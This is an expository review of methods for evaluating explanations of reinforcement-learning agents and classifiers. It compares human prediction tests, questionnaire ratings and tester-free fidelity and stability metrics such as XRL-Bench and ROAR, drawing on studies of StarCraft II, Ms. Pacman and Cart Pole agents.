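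Koujalgi and colleagues use the agent's own value estimates to measure how wrong a prediction was. Loss in value is the value of the agent's choice minus the value of the choice the tester predicted. Loss in rank is how many places lower the predicted choice ranks in the agent's order of preference. Both measures are zero when the tester predicts the agent's choice correctly.

Two errors can have the same loss in rank but different losses in value. On the first move, the agent gave its best square a value of 0.2118 and its second-best square 0.2009. On the second move, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. A tester who picked the second-best square would lose one place in rank each time, but 0.0109 in value on the first move and 0.0427 on the second. The first error is more forgivable because the two squares were much closer in value. Loss in rank is still useful when an agent's values have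 no clear meaning, because any set of values can be put in order.

Ranks can also be converted to school grades. On this board, a tester gets an A for choosing one of the agent's top four squares, a B for one of the next four, and so on down to an F for anything below sixteenth place. To score a whole group, Koujalgi and colleagues count the testers' votes for each square and compare the resulting ranking with the agent's. They had to adjust the standard formula for comparing two rankings, because under it a group in which every tester was right scored only 0.57 out of 1.

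Partial credit changed the results modestly. When Koujalgi and colleagues counted only hits, they found no significant differences between the groups. When they used loss in rank, they found one, on the first move. Testers who saw a particular pair of displays missed by an average of 15.4 places, compared with 10.6 for those who saw none and between 5.1 and 9.6 for the other groups (p = .042). This pair of displays may have confused people, but the groups had only about 11 members each, and a p-value this close to the usual threshold of .05 is weak evidence when researchers have examined several moves. Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment with 124 participants, in which the agent had four options at each of 14 decisions, and found no significant differences with either kind of scoring.

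The validity of a scoring method does not depend on how many significant results it produces. Partial credit can remove a floor effect caused by counting near misses as failures, but it can't help when everyone gives the same answer. For example, nearly everyone predicted the fourth move, which won the game. A researcher who wants to compare explanations has to replace a question like that with a harder one.

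Partial credit also requires an agent that assigns a value to every option, and some agents output only the action they choose. Even when these values are available, a tester who has misunderstood the agent can score well. Suppose the soldier values going north to guard the villager at 0.50 and going east to attack a skeleton at 0.49. A tester who wrongly thinks the soldier's only goal is to kill skeletons will predict "east" and lose almost no credit. Researchers should therefore report the plain hit rate alongside any graded score.

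### The StarCraft II experiment

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) ran a prediction test with a proper control group and asked the same people for ratings. The agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, choosing among four actions based on nine variables.

The researchers draw their model of causes and effects by hand, as a graph, and a program learns the strength of each effect while the agent trains. When someone asks why the agent did not build barracks, for example, the program compares the consequences of barracks with those of the supply depots the agent built instead. It answers that more supply depots are desirable because the agent's goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

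Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon's crowd-work site and split them equally into four groups. One group received short causal explanations like the one above, and another received more detailed ones. A third received an older type of explanation, which only names a variable that the action is likely to increase. The fourth received no explanations.

All participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions, and those who failed a check could not continue. They then watched five 15-second clips. After each clip, participants in the explanation groups could ask as many "why?" and "why not?" questions as they liked. For the test, all participants watched eight new ten-second clips and predicted what the agent would do next. In four of these, the agent acted for reasons they had already seen, though the numbers in the game were different. In the other four, participants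 had to combine reasons from different clips.

A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none, so the maximum was 16. The scale is odd because a participant could score 8 by always answering "I don't know", and the group without explanations averaged only 8.53. Madumal and colleagues therefore rescored the answers with no points for "I don't know". The averages barely changed, so hardly anyone had given that answer. Dividing the rescored averages by 16 gives the hit rates.

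| Explanations | Average score out of 16 | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

The short causal explanations beat no explanation by 2.4 points (95% interval 0.5 to 4.3, p = .006) and the older type by about 2 points (p = .034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from any of the others. Participants did slightly worse on the four unfamiliar cases than on the familiar ones.

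The 68% is hard to judge because the chance level is unclear. Madumal and colleagues write that participants chose from three options and that the choices included "I don't know". If there were three real actions, chance was 33%, and every group did much better than guessing. If "I don't know" was one of the three, chance was 50%, and the group without explanations had learned almost nothing from the clips. The comparison between groups holds either way, since they all faced the same choices.

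Madumal and colleagues also wrote a program that predicts the agent's actions from the causal model. In StarCraft II, its predictions were correct up to 95% of the time. The gap between its accuracy and the participants' suggests that people picked up only part of the information in the model, although the program and the participants were tested on different questions.

The ratings were less consistent. Participants rated explanations on four qualities, using items from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale. The short causal explanations scored significantly higher than the older type for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, by 0.7 to 1.0 points on a five-point scale. Participants who received them also predicted the agent better, but did not rate their own understanding significantly higher. Madumal and colleagues had expected trust to rise with understanding, but it did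 not differ significantly on any of four items. They suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. The second possibility is a good reason not to treat the trust result as a failure of the explanations.

In a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants first wrote 240 explanations of their own. Most referred to a future action that the current one would make possible, such as training soldiers now in order to attack later. This seems to support the link between explaining and predicting, but the participants wrote their explanations on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next action, which probably encouraged them to write about the future. The researchers then built explanations that mention the later action and tested them with 90 people in three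 scenarios. They report better prediction and satisfaction than with two older methods.

### Explanations written by a language model

A 2025 experiment used the other form of the test, in which people see an explanation when they predict. Its agents, a medic and an engineer, search a grid of 20 rooms after a disaster. The engineer removes rubble and the medic rescues victims.

The researchers first trained a decision tree to copy an agent's behaviour. For any given move, the tree follows one branch, which is a short list of facts such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". A language model received this list and wrote a sentence or two explaining the move. The researchers compared these explanations with three other kinds. The language model wrote the first kind from examples of the agent's past situations and actions instead of the branch. The second was the branch itself in fixed wording, and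 a human expert wrote the third.

Twenty-nine people, mostly university students, watched animations of an agent and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false, and predicted again. The researchers report the results as odds ratios, where the odds of a correct prediction are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong.

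| Branch-based explanation compared with | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 14.2 | 6.0 to 33 |
| Explanation from past examples | 18.1 | 5.4 to 61 |
| Branch in fixed wording | 4.0 | 1.5 to 11 |

The intervals are based on the standard errors the researchers report. The main text and the appendix list the hypotheses in different orders, so it is easy to match these ratios to the wrong comparisons. The appendix names the comparison beside each number, so the table follows the appendix.

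When the odds of a correct prediction increase 14-fold, the hit rate rises by a smaller factor. If people were right 40% of the time without an explanation, their odds were 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 14.2 gives about 9.5, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 90%. If they started at 20%, they would reach 78%, which is also a very large gain.

Everyone first made the prediction without an explanation, so part of the improvement could come from looking at the same case twice. People who read the explanations based on past examples also had a second look but did no better than people with no explanation, which helps to rule this out. Since the fixed wording came from the same branch, the advantage over it suggests that turning the list of facts into a readable account of what the agent was trying to do helped people use those facts.

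More seriously, the explanations may have given away the answer. The instructions told participants to predict the agent's move according to the explanation, and an explanation might say that the engineer was heading for rubble in a particular room. A participant who trusted this explanation could work out the next move from the map. Her success would show that the explanation was clear and had identified the right destination, but not that she could predict the agent in a new situation without help, as Madumal and colleagues' participants had to do.

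The human expert's explanations did not lead to significantly better predictions than the branch-based ones (p = .455). But the comparison used only 16 pairs of answers in which only one of the two explanations led to a correct prediction, so it could have missed a real difference. Participants also could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements, and false statements had no significant effect on their predictions, so a good hit rate doesn't guarantee that everything in an explanation is true.

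The researchers separately asked participants which of two explanations was more helpful for understanding the agent's next action. Participants preferred the human expert's explanations to the branch-based ones, although the two had led to similar predictions. They showed no significant preference for the branch-based explanations over those based on past examples, although the odds of a correct prediction were 18 times higher with the branch-based ones. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but had still rated it as equal or better because it could have been true of some other agent.

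## The case for measuring explanations without people

A researcher can compare the explanation with the agent directly, without asking or testing people. Xiong and colleagues built XRL-Bench to do this, and they have three main objections to human testers. Testers differ in competence, so two studies of the same explanation may reach different conclusions. Testing also takes a lot of time and labour. Finally, people tend to favour simple explanations, so a researcher who relies on them too heavily may measure how persuasive an explanation is and overlook how transparent it makes the system.

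Experts can also believe a plausible but false explanation, so paying for more and better testers may not solve the problem. If an explanation is supposed to identify what drives the agent's choices, the obvious check is to change those things and see whether the choices change. A program can do this for thousands of situations, and anyone who reruns it should get nearly the same result.

XRL-Bench measures an explanation's fidelity to the agent and its stability under small changes to the input.

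### The five metrics

All five metrics need an explanation that gives each feature of the agent's input an importance weight. For the four fidelity metrics, the researcher ranks the features by weight, alters the k most or least important ones, and runs the policy again.

The first metric is AIM, the accuracy after masking important features. The researcher replaces the top k features with a reference value, such as zero, and counts how often the agent still chooses the same action. Xiong and colleagues describe this in words, which amount to:

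AIM(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[π(xᵢ with its top k features masked) = π(xᵢ)]

Here N is the number of situations, xᵢ is one of them, and π(xᵢ) is the policy's action in that situation. If the features in the explanation are the ones that matter, masking them should often change the action, so a low AIM is good.

AUM is the same calculation with the k least important features masked. Masking them should change the output little, so a high AUM is good. The tables in the XRL-Bench paper also mark higher values as better, and "accuracy" means agreement. The paper's text evidently makes a mistake when it describes AUM as the "degree of disparity" between the outputs before and after masking, since that would make a low score good.

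The other two fidelity metrics add a little random noise to the features and leave the rest of the input alone. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, is the average change in the model's output:

PGI = E[|f(x) − f(x′)|]

Here f(x) is the model's output for situation x, x′ is a copy of x with noise added to its top k features, and E is the average over many random copies. PGU is calculated the same way, except that the noise is added to the bottom k features.

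Relative input stability, RIS, compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input:

RIS = max over x′ of ‖(eₓ − eₓ′)/eₓ‖ ÷ max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε)

In this formula, eₓ is the list of importance weights for x, and x′ is any situation slightly different from x. The double bars turn a list of proportional changes into a single size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every input changes by 1% and every weight changes by 5%, the ratio is 5. RIS is the largest such ratio over all x′, so despite its name, a higher RIS means a less stable explanation.

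| Metric | What the researcher changes | Good score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIM | Masks the most important features | Low |
| AUM | Masks the least important features | High |
| PGI | Adds noise to the most important features | High |
| PGU | Adds noise to the least important features | Low |
| RIS | Varies the input slightly and explains it again | Low |

### A masking example

One game in XRL-Bench is Cart Pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent sees four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. Suppose it followed a simple rule, in arbitrary units:

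score = position + velocity + 4 × angle + 2 × rotation speed

It pushes right if the score is positive and left if negative. Explanation A ranks the angle as the most important feature and position as the least, and Explanation B swaps the two.

| Position, velocity, angle, rotation | Original score | Angle masked | Position masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, −1, 0.5, −0.2 | 1.1 (right) | −0.9 (left) | 0.6 (right) |
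| −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −1.0 (left) | 1.0 (right) | −0.5 (left) |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 | 3.5 (right) | 2.5 (right) | 2.5 (right) |
| 1, −1, 0.5, −0.75 | 0.5 (right) | −1.5 (left) | −0.5 (left) |

The agent keeps its original action in one of four situations when the angle is set to zero, and in three when the position is set to zero. For k = 1, explanation A therefore has an AIM of 0.25 and an AUM of 0.75, while B has an AIM of 0.75 and an AUM of 0.25, so A is better on both measures.

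The noise metrics give the same result. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a feature by about 0.08 on average. Noise in the position therefore changes the score by about 0.08, and noise in the angle changes it by about 0.32 because the rule multiplies the angle by 4. A has a PGI of 0.32 and a PGU of 0.08, while B has a PGI of 0.08 and a PGU of 0.32.

If A and B each keep their own weights constant across situations, both get a perfect stability score (RIS) of zero, even though B is wrong. A good RIS is useful only if the explanation also has high fidelity.

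### The benchmark's results

Xiong and colleagues compared seven explanation methods on four games with numerical inputs, and five of those methods on two games with screenshots as inputs. They calculated the fidelity metrics for many values of k and reported the area under the resulting curve, so the scores do not depend on one choice of k.

One of the seven methods, TabularSHAP, is their own. It trains a set of decision trees to copy the agent's choices, then uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for each choice among the features. Its explanations describe the trees, so they can be wrong about the agent wherever the trees fail to match it.

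TabularSHAP had the best score in seven of the eight comparisons that used masking (AIM and AUM in four games). It lost the eighth, AUM in Flappy Bird, by 0.566 to 0.573. On PGI and PGU it was best in only one of eight comparisons. TabularLIME, which fits a simple model to the agent's behaviour around a single input, was best in four, and methods that use the slopes of the network's output were best in the other three.

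The results for Cart Pole show how far the metrics can disagree. Integrated gradients, in this table, is one of the slope-based methods.

| Method | AIM (low is good) | AUM (high is good) | PGI (high is good) | PGU (low is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

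TabularSHAP identified the important features best according to the masking metrics. But it did badly on the noise metrics, PGI and PGU, because adding noise to the features it ranked as unimportant changed the output more than adding noise to those it ranked as important. This may be partly because TabularSHAP's trees learn to copy the agent's actions, whereas PGI and PGU measure changes in the network's numerical output. Xiong and colleagues blame the noise metrics, saying that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical framework. But the masking metrics also perturb features, by setting them to zero, which is usually a larger change than adding noise.

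Xiong and colleagues' scoring rule also favours some methods. Importance weights can be negative, so they ranked the features once by raw weight and once by absolute size, and kept the better result. Two of the seven methods produce only positive weights, so their two rankings are identical and they can't benefit from this choice.

The slope-based method DeepSHAP had the lowest RIS, a measure of stability, in three of the six games. TabularSHAP had the lowest only in the basketball game and was a close second to DeepSHAP in the moon-landing game.

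The benchmark has no baseline to show what a useless explanation would score. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), an earlier benchmark for systems that classify data, included one by assigning the weights at random. On a lending data set with 23 features, random weights had a PGI of 0.039. SHAP, a widely used method from the same family as TabularSHAP, scored 0.045, and the best methods scored 0.076. Without the random baseline, readers could not have known that SHAP barely did better than chance.

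Xiong and colleagues also describe a practical use of TabularSHAP. Computer-controlled fighters in a commercial game kept attacking twice before a special move that experts use after one attack. According to the explanation, the main reason was that the game had marked the special move as unavailable. The engineers traced this to a bug that made the game treat a fighter as off the ground after an attack. Once the bug was fixed, the fighters learned the expert combination. This is only one case, and nobody checked how long the engineers would have needed without the explanation. It is still probably the paper's best evidence that the method is useful, and it came from people using an explanation to do their jobs.

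### Rosenfeld's four metrics

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that user studies alone can suffer from confirmation bias. A researcher who believes in an explanation may design a study that is likely to confirm it. If the explanation follows a different logic from the system's, satisfied users prove little, because they have approved of something the system does not do. Rosenfeld therefore wants researchers to measure the explanation itself, either instead of a user study or as part of one. He proposes four quantities:

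- D is the difference in performance between the black-box system and the best transparent model.
- R is the number of rules in the explanation.
- F is the number of features that the explanation uses.
- S is the explanation's stability.

D measures what a user gains by accepting a system she can't inspect. In Rosenfeld's example, a black-box system detects cancer with 99.5% accuracy and a transparent model with 95.5%. He subtracts a penalty for opacity, δ, from the black box's accuracy. The black box is worth using only if δ is less than 0.04, the difference between the two accuracies. If a more understandable model reached 99%, δ would have to be less than 0.005.

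R and F penalize complexity by λ × (size − c), where c is the number of rules or features allowed without penalty and λ is the penalty for each additional one. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02. If the transparent cancer model had five rules, its score would fall from 95.5% to 93.5%.

Rosenfeld measures S by resampling the data slightly, generating the explanation again and calculating how much the two versions overlap. Suppose one explanation of the soldier uses the villager, the nearest skeleton and the bridge, and the other uses the villager, the nearest skeleton and the cave. They share two of the four features, so their similarity is 0.5 and the penalty is λ × (1 − 0.5).

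These numbers are easy to compute, but D does not measure fidelity as well as Rosenfeld suggests. He writes that two models are equivalent if δ is zero, but two models that are each 99.5% accurate could fail on different patients and so disagree about 1% of them. In his example, the system and the radiologists miss different cancers. Qing and colleagues describe a more direct measure for when researchers replace an agent with an understandable version, which is the distance between the two policies. For explanations added afterwards, they suggest changing the agent's actions in the situations the explanation marks as significant and recording how much its total reward changes.

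Rosenfeld also claims that his metrics cannot suffer from confirmation bias, but researchers can still bring that bias to their choice of metric. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that different quality metrics rank explanation methods inconsistently, so a developer can pick one that favors her own method. A team that reported only AIM and AUM for Cart Pole could present TabularSHAP as a clear winner.

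### Inputs that the agent never meets

Masking a number by setting it to zero is meant to hide it from the agent, but the agent usually can't tell that the number is missing. In Cart Pole, an angle of zero means that the pole is upright, so masking the angle gives the agent false information. In the soldier's game, setting the villager's coordinates to zero might put her in a corner of the map, inside a wall. The agent may never have seen such a situation in training, so if it behaves differently, the cause could be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of important information.

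In the XRL-Bench test on Pong, one of the games with screenshots, Xiong and colleagues masked the pixels that each method rated unimportant. The AUM scores were only 0.148 to 0.169. The agent has six actions, so choosing uniformly at random would match its original action about 17% of the time. The masking seems to have disrupted the agent so badly that the scores are weak evidence of which pixels mattered.

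*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers take the features that an explanation marks as important, mask them throughout the data, train a new model on the masked data and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on masked inputs, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than the unfamiliarity of the inputs. The drawback is the amount of training, which the researchers repeated five times for every method and level of masking. ROAR can also miss important features if several carry the same information, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are masked.

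Retraining an agent produces a different agent, which may have learned to rely on other features, so the result may not apply to the one that needed explaining. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) questions whether retraining is always necessary. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ranking methods by ROAR scores alone can mislead, because the structure of the data affects the scores regardless of how good the model or explanation is.

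A method can also score well because it works the same way as the metric. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) tested four methods for finding the database columns that matter to a model. Three hid columns the same way as the fidelity metric and had similar scores, while the fourth hid them differently and its scores differed significantly. On another task, two methods disagreed noticeably about which columns mattered but had nearly the same fidelity, so a fidelity score may not show which of two conflicting explanations to believe.

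Haufe and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a person can draw a false conclusion from an explanation with an excellent score. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. Masking age makes the model worse, so an explanation that lists age as important scores well on a masking metric. A doctor who reads it may wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease. The explanation is still faithful in the sense used here, because the model does use age.

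### When an explanation ought to change

Stability has a similar problem. If the soldier attacks when a skeleton is two tiles away and retreats when it is one tile away, a good explanation should change between the two situations, but RIS may count that change as a fault. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) avoids the most obvious cases by defining RIS to compare only neighbours for which the model makes the same prediction. The formula printed in the XRL-Bench paper omits this condition.

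Even the original condition may not be enough, because a model can reach the same output by a different route. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues therefore added two versions that compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's internal activity or in its raw output. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) repeats the complaint that existing metrics may unfairly penalise changes in an explanation. Another definition, quoted in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), requires an explanation to stay the same only when unimportant features vary, so applying it requires knowing which features are unimportant.

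The rankings also depend on the setting. In tests by Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues on neural networks, SmoothGrad was the most stable method on the internal and output versions of the measure. In OpenXAI, on simpler models and synthetic data, SmoothGrad had a logarithmic output score of 11.25, close to the 12.34 for random weights and far worse than the −0.70 for integrated gradients. A developer could not safely rely on either result to choose a method for her own agent.

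According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), averaging an explanation over nearby inputs makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, does not reduce its fidelity, meaning how well it predicts changes in the model's output.

### What the scores leave out

XRL-Bench can't score the sentence about protecting the villager, or a video of the soldier in a similar situation, because neither gives every feature a weight. Qing and colleagues acknowledge that each current tester-free metric suits a specific type of explanation. A developer choosing between a heat map and a written reason can ask people to predict the soldier's moves with each, but she can't compare the two by AIM score.

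The five metrics also don't show whether anyone can read the explanation. In the basketball game, an explanation consists of 520 weights, and XRL-Bench gives credit for ranking all of them correctly, though a person might look at only the first five. A complete printout of the agent's network would match the agent perfectly and explain nothing to most people. Rosenfeld's R and F address this, and he doubts that a decision tree with thousands of rules counts as explainable. But he suggests user studies to find the right value of λ, so deciding how much complexity is too much still requires human testers.

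Qing and colleagues describe assessment without human testers as rigorous and fair, but they concede that the lack of human feedback may make it an imprecise measure of whether an explanation is correct.

Defenders can reply that fidelity has to come first. Rosenfeld argues that an explanation without it gives no basis for calling a system safe or unbiased. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to establish that explanations are correct before working on robustness or on presenting them in a way that suits human thinking. They add that human judgement can't be the only check, because experts would reject a correct explanation if the model used a real pattern they didn't know about.

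This reply is convincing for an auditor who wants to know whether a hiring system uses applicants' sex. If the explanation is wrong about that, making it easier to read only misleads more people. The reply is less convincing for the player who farms beside the soldier. A rough account that predicts nearly all of the soldier's moves could keep her safe even if the network works differently.

Even where fidelity is necessary, it does not guarantee understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments with people to come first, but Xiong and colleagues report none. In Cart Pole, they measured an AIM of 0.134 for TabularSHAP and 0.377 for DeepSHAP, but they did not test whether people who saw TabularSHAP's weights understood the agent any better.

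## Do users' ratings track what they have understood?

Researchers could save a lot of work by using questionnaires instead of prediction tests if the explanations that people rate highly were also the ones that help them predict the system. Several studies that collected both ratings and predictions from the same people bear on three claims: that ratings put explanation methods in the wrong order, that individuals misjudge how much they have understood, and that ratings measure something else worth knowing. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, if everyone overrated their own understanding by the same amount, average ratings would still identify the best method.

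### An early controlled test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations of two small neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The testers were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 answers. They saw five kinds of explanation:

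- LIME, which XRL-Bench included as TabularLIME, lists the features with the most weight.
- Anchor gives a rule under which the network's output will probably stay the same.
- Prototype shows the most similar known example.
- Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the output flips.
- Composite combines the other four.

A LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, so a tester who saw one beside a test question could copy the answer. Hase and Bansal prevented this by explaining only inputs that were not in the test. In the forward test, testers studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the network's output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

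In the counterfactual test, the testers saw an input, the network's output for it and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original output.

The test used equal numbers of inputs that the network got right and wrong, so that testers could not succeed by working out the true answer. Testers also had to answer every question. Otherwise a method whose explanations cover only a few inputs could have scored well because testers skipped the rest.

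In one counterfactual question, the network had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME had identified as the positive words. The output stayed positive. Three of six answers were correct before the explanations, and five of six were correct with LIME or Prototype explanations.

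Few of the explanations helped this much overall. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the average answer on a seven-point scale to the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

| Method | Change, reviews | Change, income | Rating, reviews | Rating, income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
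| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant (95% interval 2.4 to 20.1 points). When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of test, Prototype improved counterfactual prediction by 9.5 points (1.0 to 18.1), and no method significantly improved forward prediction. Together, these analyses make 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one would be significant at the usual threshold by chance even if no explanation worked. No participants repeated the test without explanations, so part of any gain may come from seeing the same material twice.

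Hase and Bansal then checked whether testers who gave an explanation a higher rating were more likely to get the matching counterfactual question right. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. On the income data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. They concluded that they had no evidence that ratings predict helpfulness, but that they had not shown there is no link. This caution is justified because the data do not rule out a gain of five points per rating step. With a gain of that size, testers would be right about 15 points more often with an explanation they rated 6 than with one they rated 3.

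An insensitive prediction test could also hide a real link between ratings and understanding. Some testers told Hase and Bansal that they had trouble remembering the examples by the time they had to predict. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by asking one test question after every two training examples. Its testers tried to predict the output of a model that detects fake hotel reviews. With a simple version of the model, testers who had seen its word weights in training were right 54.5% of the time, and those who had seen no explanations were right 53.1%.

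But Arora and colleagues also asked people to edit reviews to lower the model's confidence. The group that had seen the weights lowered it by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 5.9. They had apparently learned something that did not show in their predictions but might have shown in their ratings.

### The Ms. Pacman experiment

Towers and colleagues asked testers to name an agent's overall goal. They used Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing an energy pill. They trained four agents, each with a different way of earning points:

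- One got a point for every dot it ate.
- One got a point for every energy pill and every ghost.
- One got half a point for every time step it survived.
- One lost half a point for every time step it survived, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

Testers saw four kinds of explanation. One was a video of the agent acting from a similar situation in its training. Another was a reward forecast, which used a chart and a short text to show the points the agent expected over the next 40 time steps. The other two were a sentence describing the agent's next action and a saliency map.

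Each of the 100 participants saw all four kinds of explanation in random order and answered four questions about each, giving 400 answers per kind. They chose each answer from a list of the four goals, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They rated their confidence after every answer, and after finishing each kind they also rated their overall confidence, how easy it had been to identify the goal, and how well the explanation had helped them understand it, all on five-point scales.

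| Explanation | Hit rate | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With the video, testers did better than chance for every goal, from 40.5% for the agent that ate dots to 69.3% for the one that hunted pills and ghosts. The reward forecast came second mostly because testers identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative expected rewards, so a tester could recognise it from a minus sign without understanding anything else about it. On the other three goals, testers averaged only about 30%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 35% from 300 answers, so they may have been guessing.

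The next-action sentence also had one good result, with testers answering 46.5% of the questions about the agent that tried to survive correctly. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers to this method, and at that rate they would have been right on 36% of those questions without reading the explanation. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, the network gave weight to different parts of the screen than people would.

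Some of the difficulty may have come from the survey. Several participants wrote that the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions. The agents also sometimes made moves that served their own goals poorly, which would mislead even a careful tester.

### Do ratings rank the methods correctly?

Testers did best with the video and also gave it the highest ratings. They did second best with the reward forecast but gave it the lowest ratings on all three questions. Towers and colleagues conclude that self-report ratings should not be used to judge whether people can act on an explanation.

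Four methods are too few to estimate a correlation. They can be ordered in 24 ways, so ratings unrelated to hit rates would still rank the methods in the same order as the hit rates one time in 24. The ratings here have a rank correlation of 0.4 with the hit rates, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a random order would give a correlation at least that high nine times in 24. For Hase and Bansal's five methods, the rank correlations between ratings and gains are similar, at 0.4 on the reviews and 0.3 on the income data. Each of these figures is consistent with either a moderate link or no link.

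Even a small set of methods can show that ratings don't always track understanding. Testers rated the video and the next-action sentence almost the same for understanding, 3.56 and 3.50, but their hit rates were 24 points apart. A developer who had only these ratings could reasonably have chosen the sentence because it is shorter, and her users would have done little better than chance.

The reward forecast's low ratings are weaker evidence. Its hit rate was clearly higher than the saliency map's, but their ratings differed by only 0.04 to 0.22 points. The next-action sentence was rated 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than the forecast, but the forecast's six-point advantage in hit rate over the sentence has a 95% interval of about 0 to 13 points, even if all the answers were independent.

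Another counterexample comes from image recognition. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that Kares and others compared three kinds of saliency map using ratings, behavioural tests and metrics that need no human testers. Which kind came out best depended on the form of evaluation.

### Studies in which both improved

In other experiments, ratings and understanding rose together. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 people videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a simple game world. The researchers had trained the agent on an unchanging map and then moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to work out what had changed.

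The explanations came from a world model, a network that predicts how the world will change after an action. Singh and colleagues added a version that works backwards and draws the scene the agent would have needed to see in order to take the right action. All participants saw the video and four snapshots from it, and 37 also saw one of these drawings beside each snapshot.

Participants answered by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. People without the drawings were right 26.5% of the time, and people with them were right 64.9% of the time. The group with drawings was also more satisfied (p = .004), trusted the system more (p = .03) and reported less mental effort.

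This is good evidence that ratings can move in the same direction as understanding. But Singh and colleagues compared a very helpful explanation with none, and they do not report whether the more satisfied individuals were also more accurate. The rise in trust is also hard to count as a success, because the agent had failed in all four scenarios.

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) asked 81 participants to predict which way an agent would go around obstacles, some of which were dangerous. One group read explanations saying, for example, that a route passed close to dangerous blue obstacles. A second saw a heat map of the agent's value estimates, a third saw the average values as numbers, and a fourth had no explanation.

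| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Called the explanation useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences about danger and goals | 86% | 81% |
| Average values | 67% | 48% |
| Heat map | 63% | 32% |
| None | 55% | – |

Each group had only about 20 people, and the sentences were significantly better for prediction only when compared with no explanation. The sentences also had the highest average ratings on everything except trust. Individuals' opinions were linked to their results too. About 89% of the people who called their explanation useful got both predictions right. However, participants learned the correct answer after each prediction, so those who had done well had a reason to call the explanation useful, whether or not they could have judged it without the feedback.

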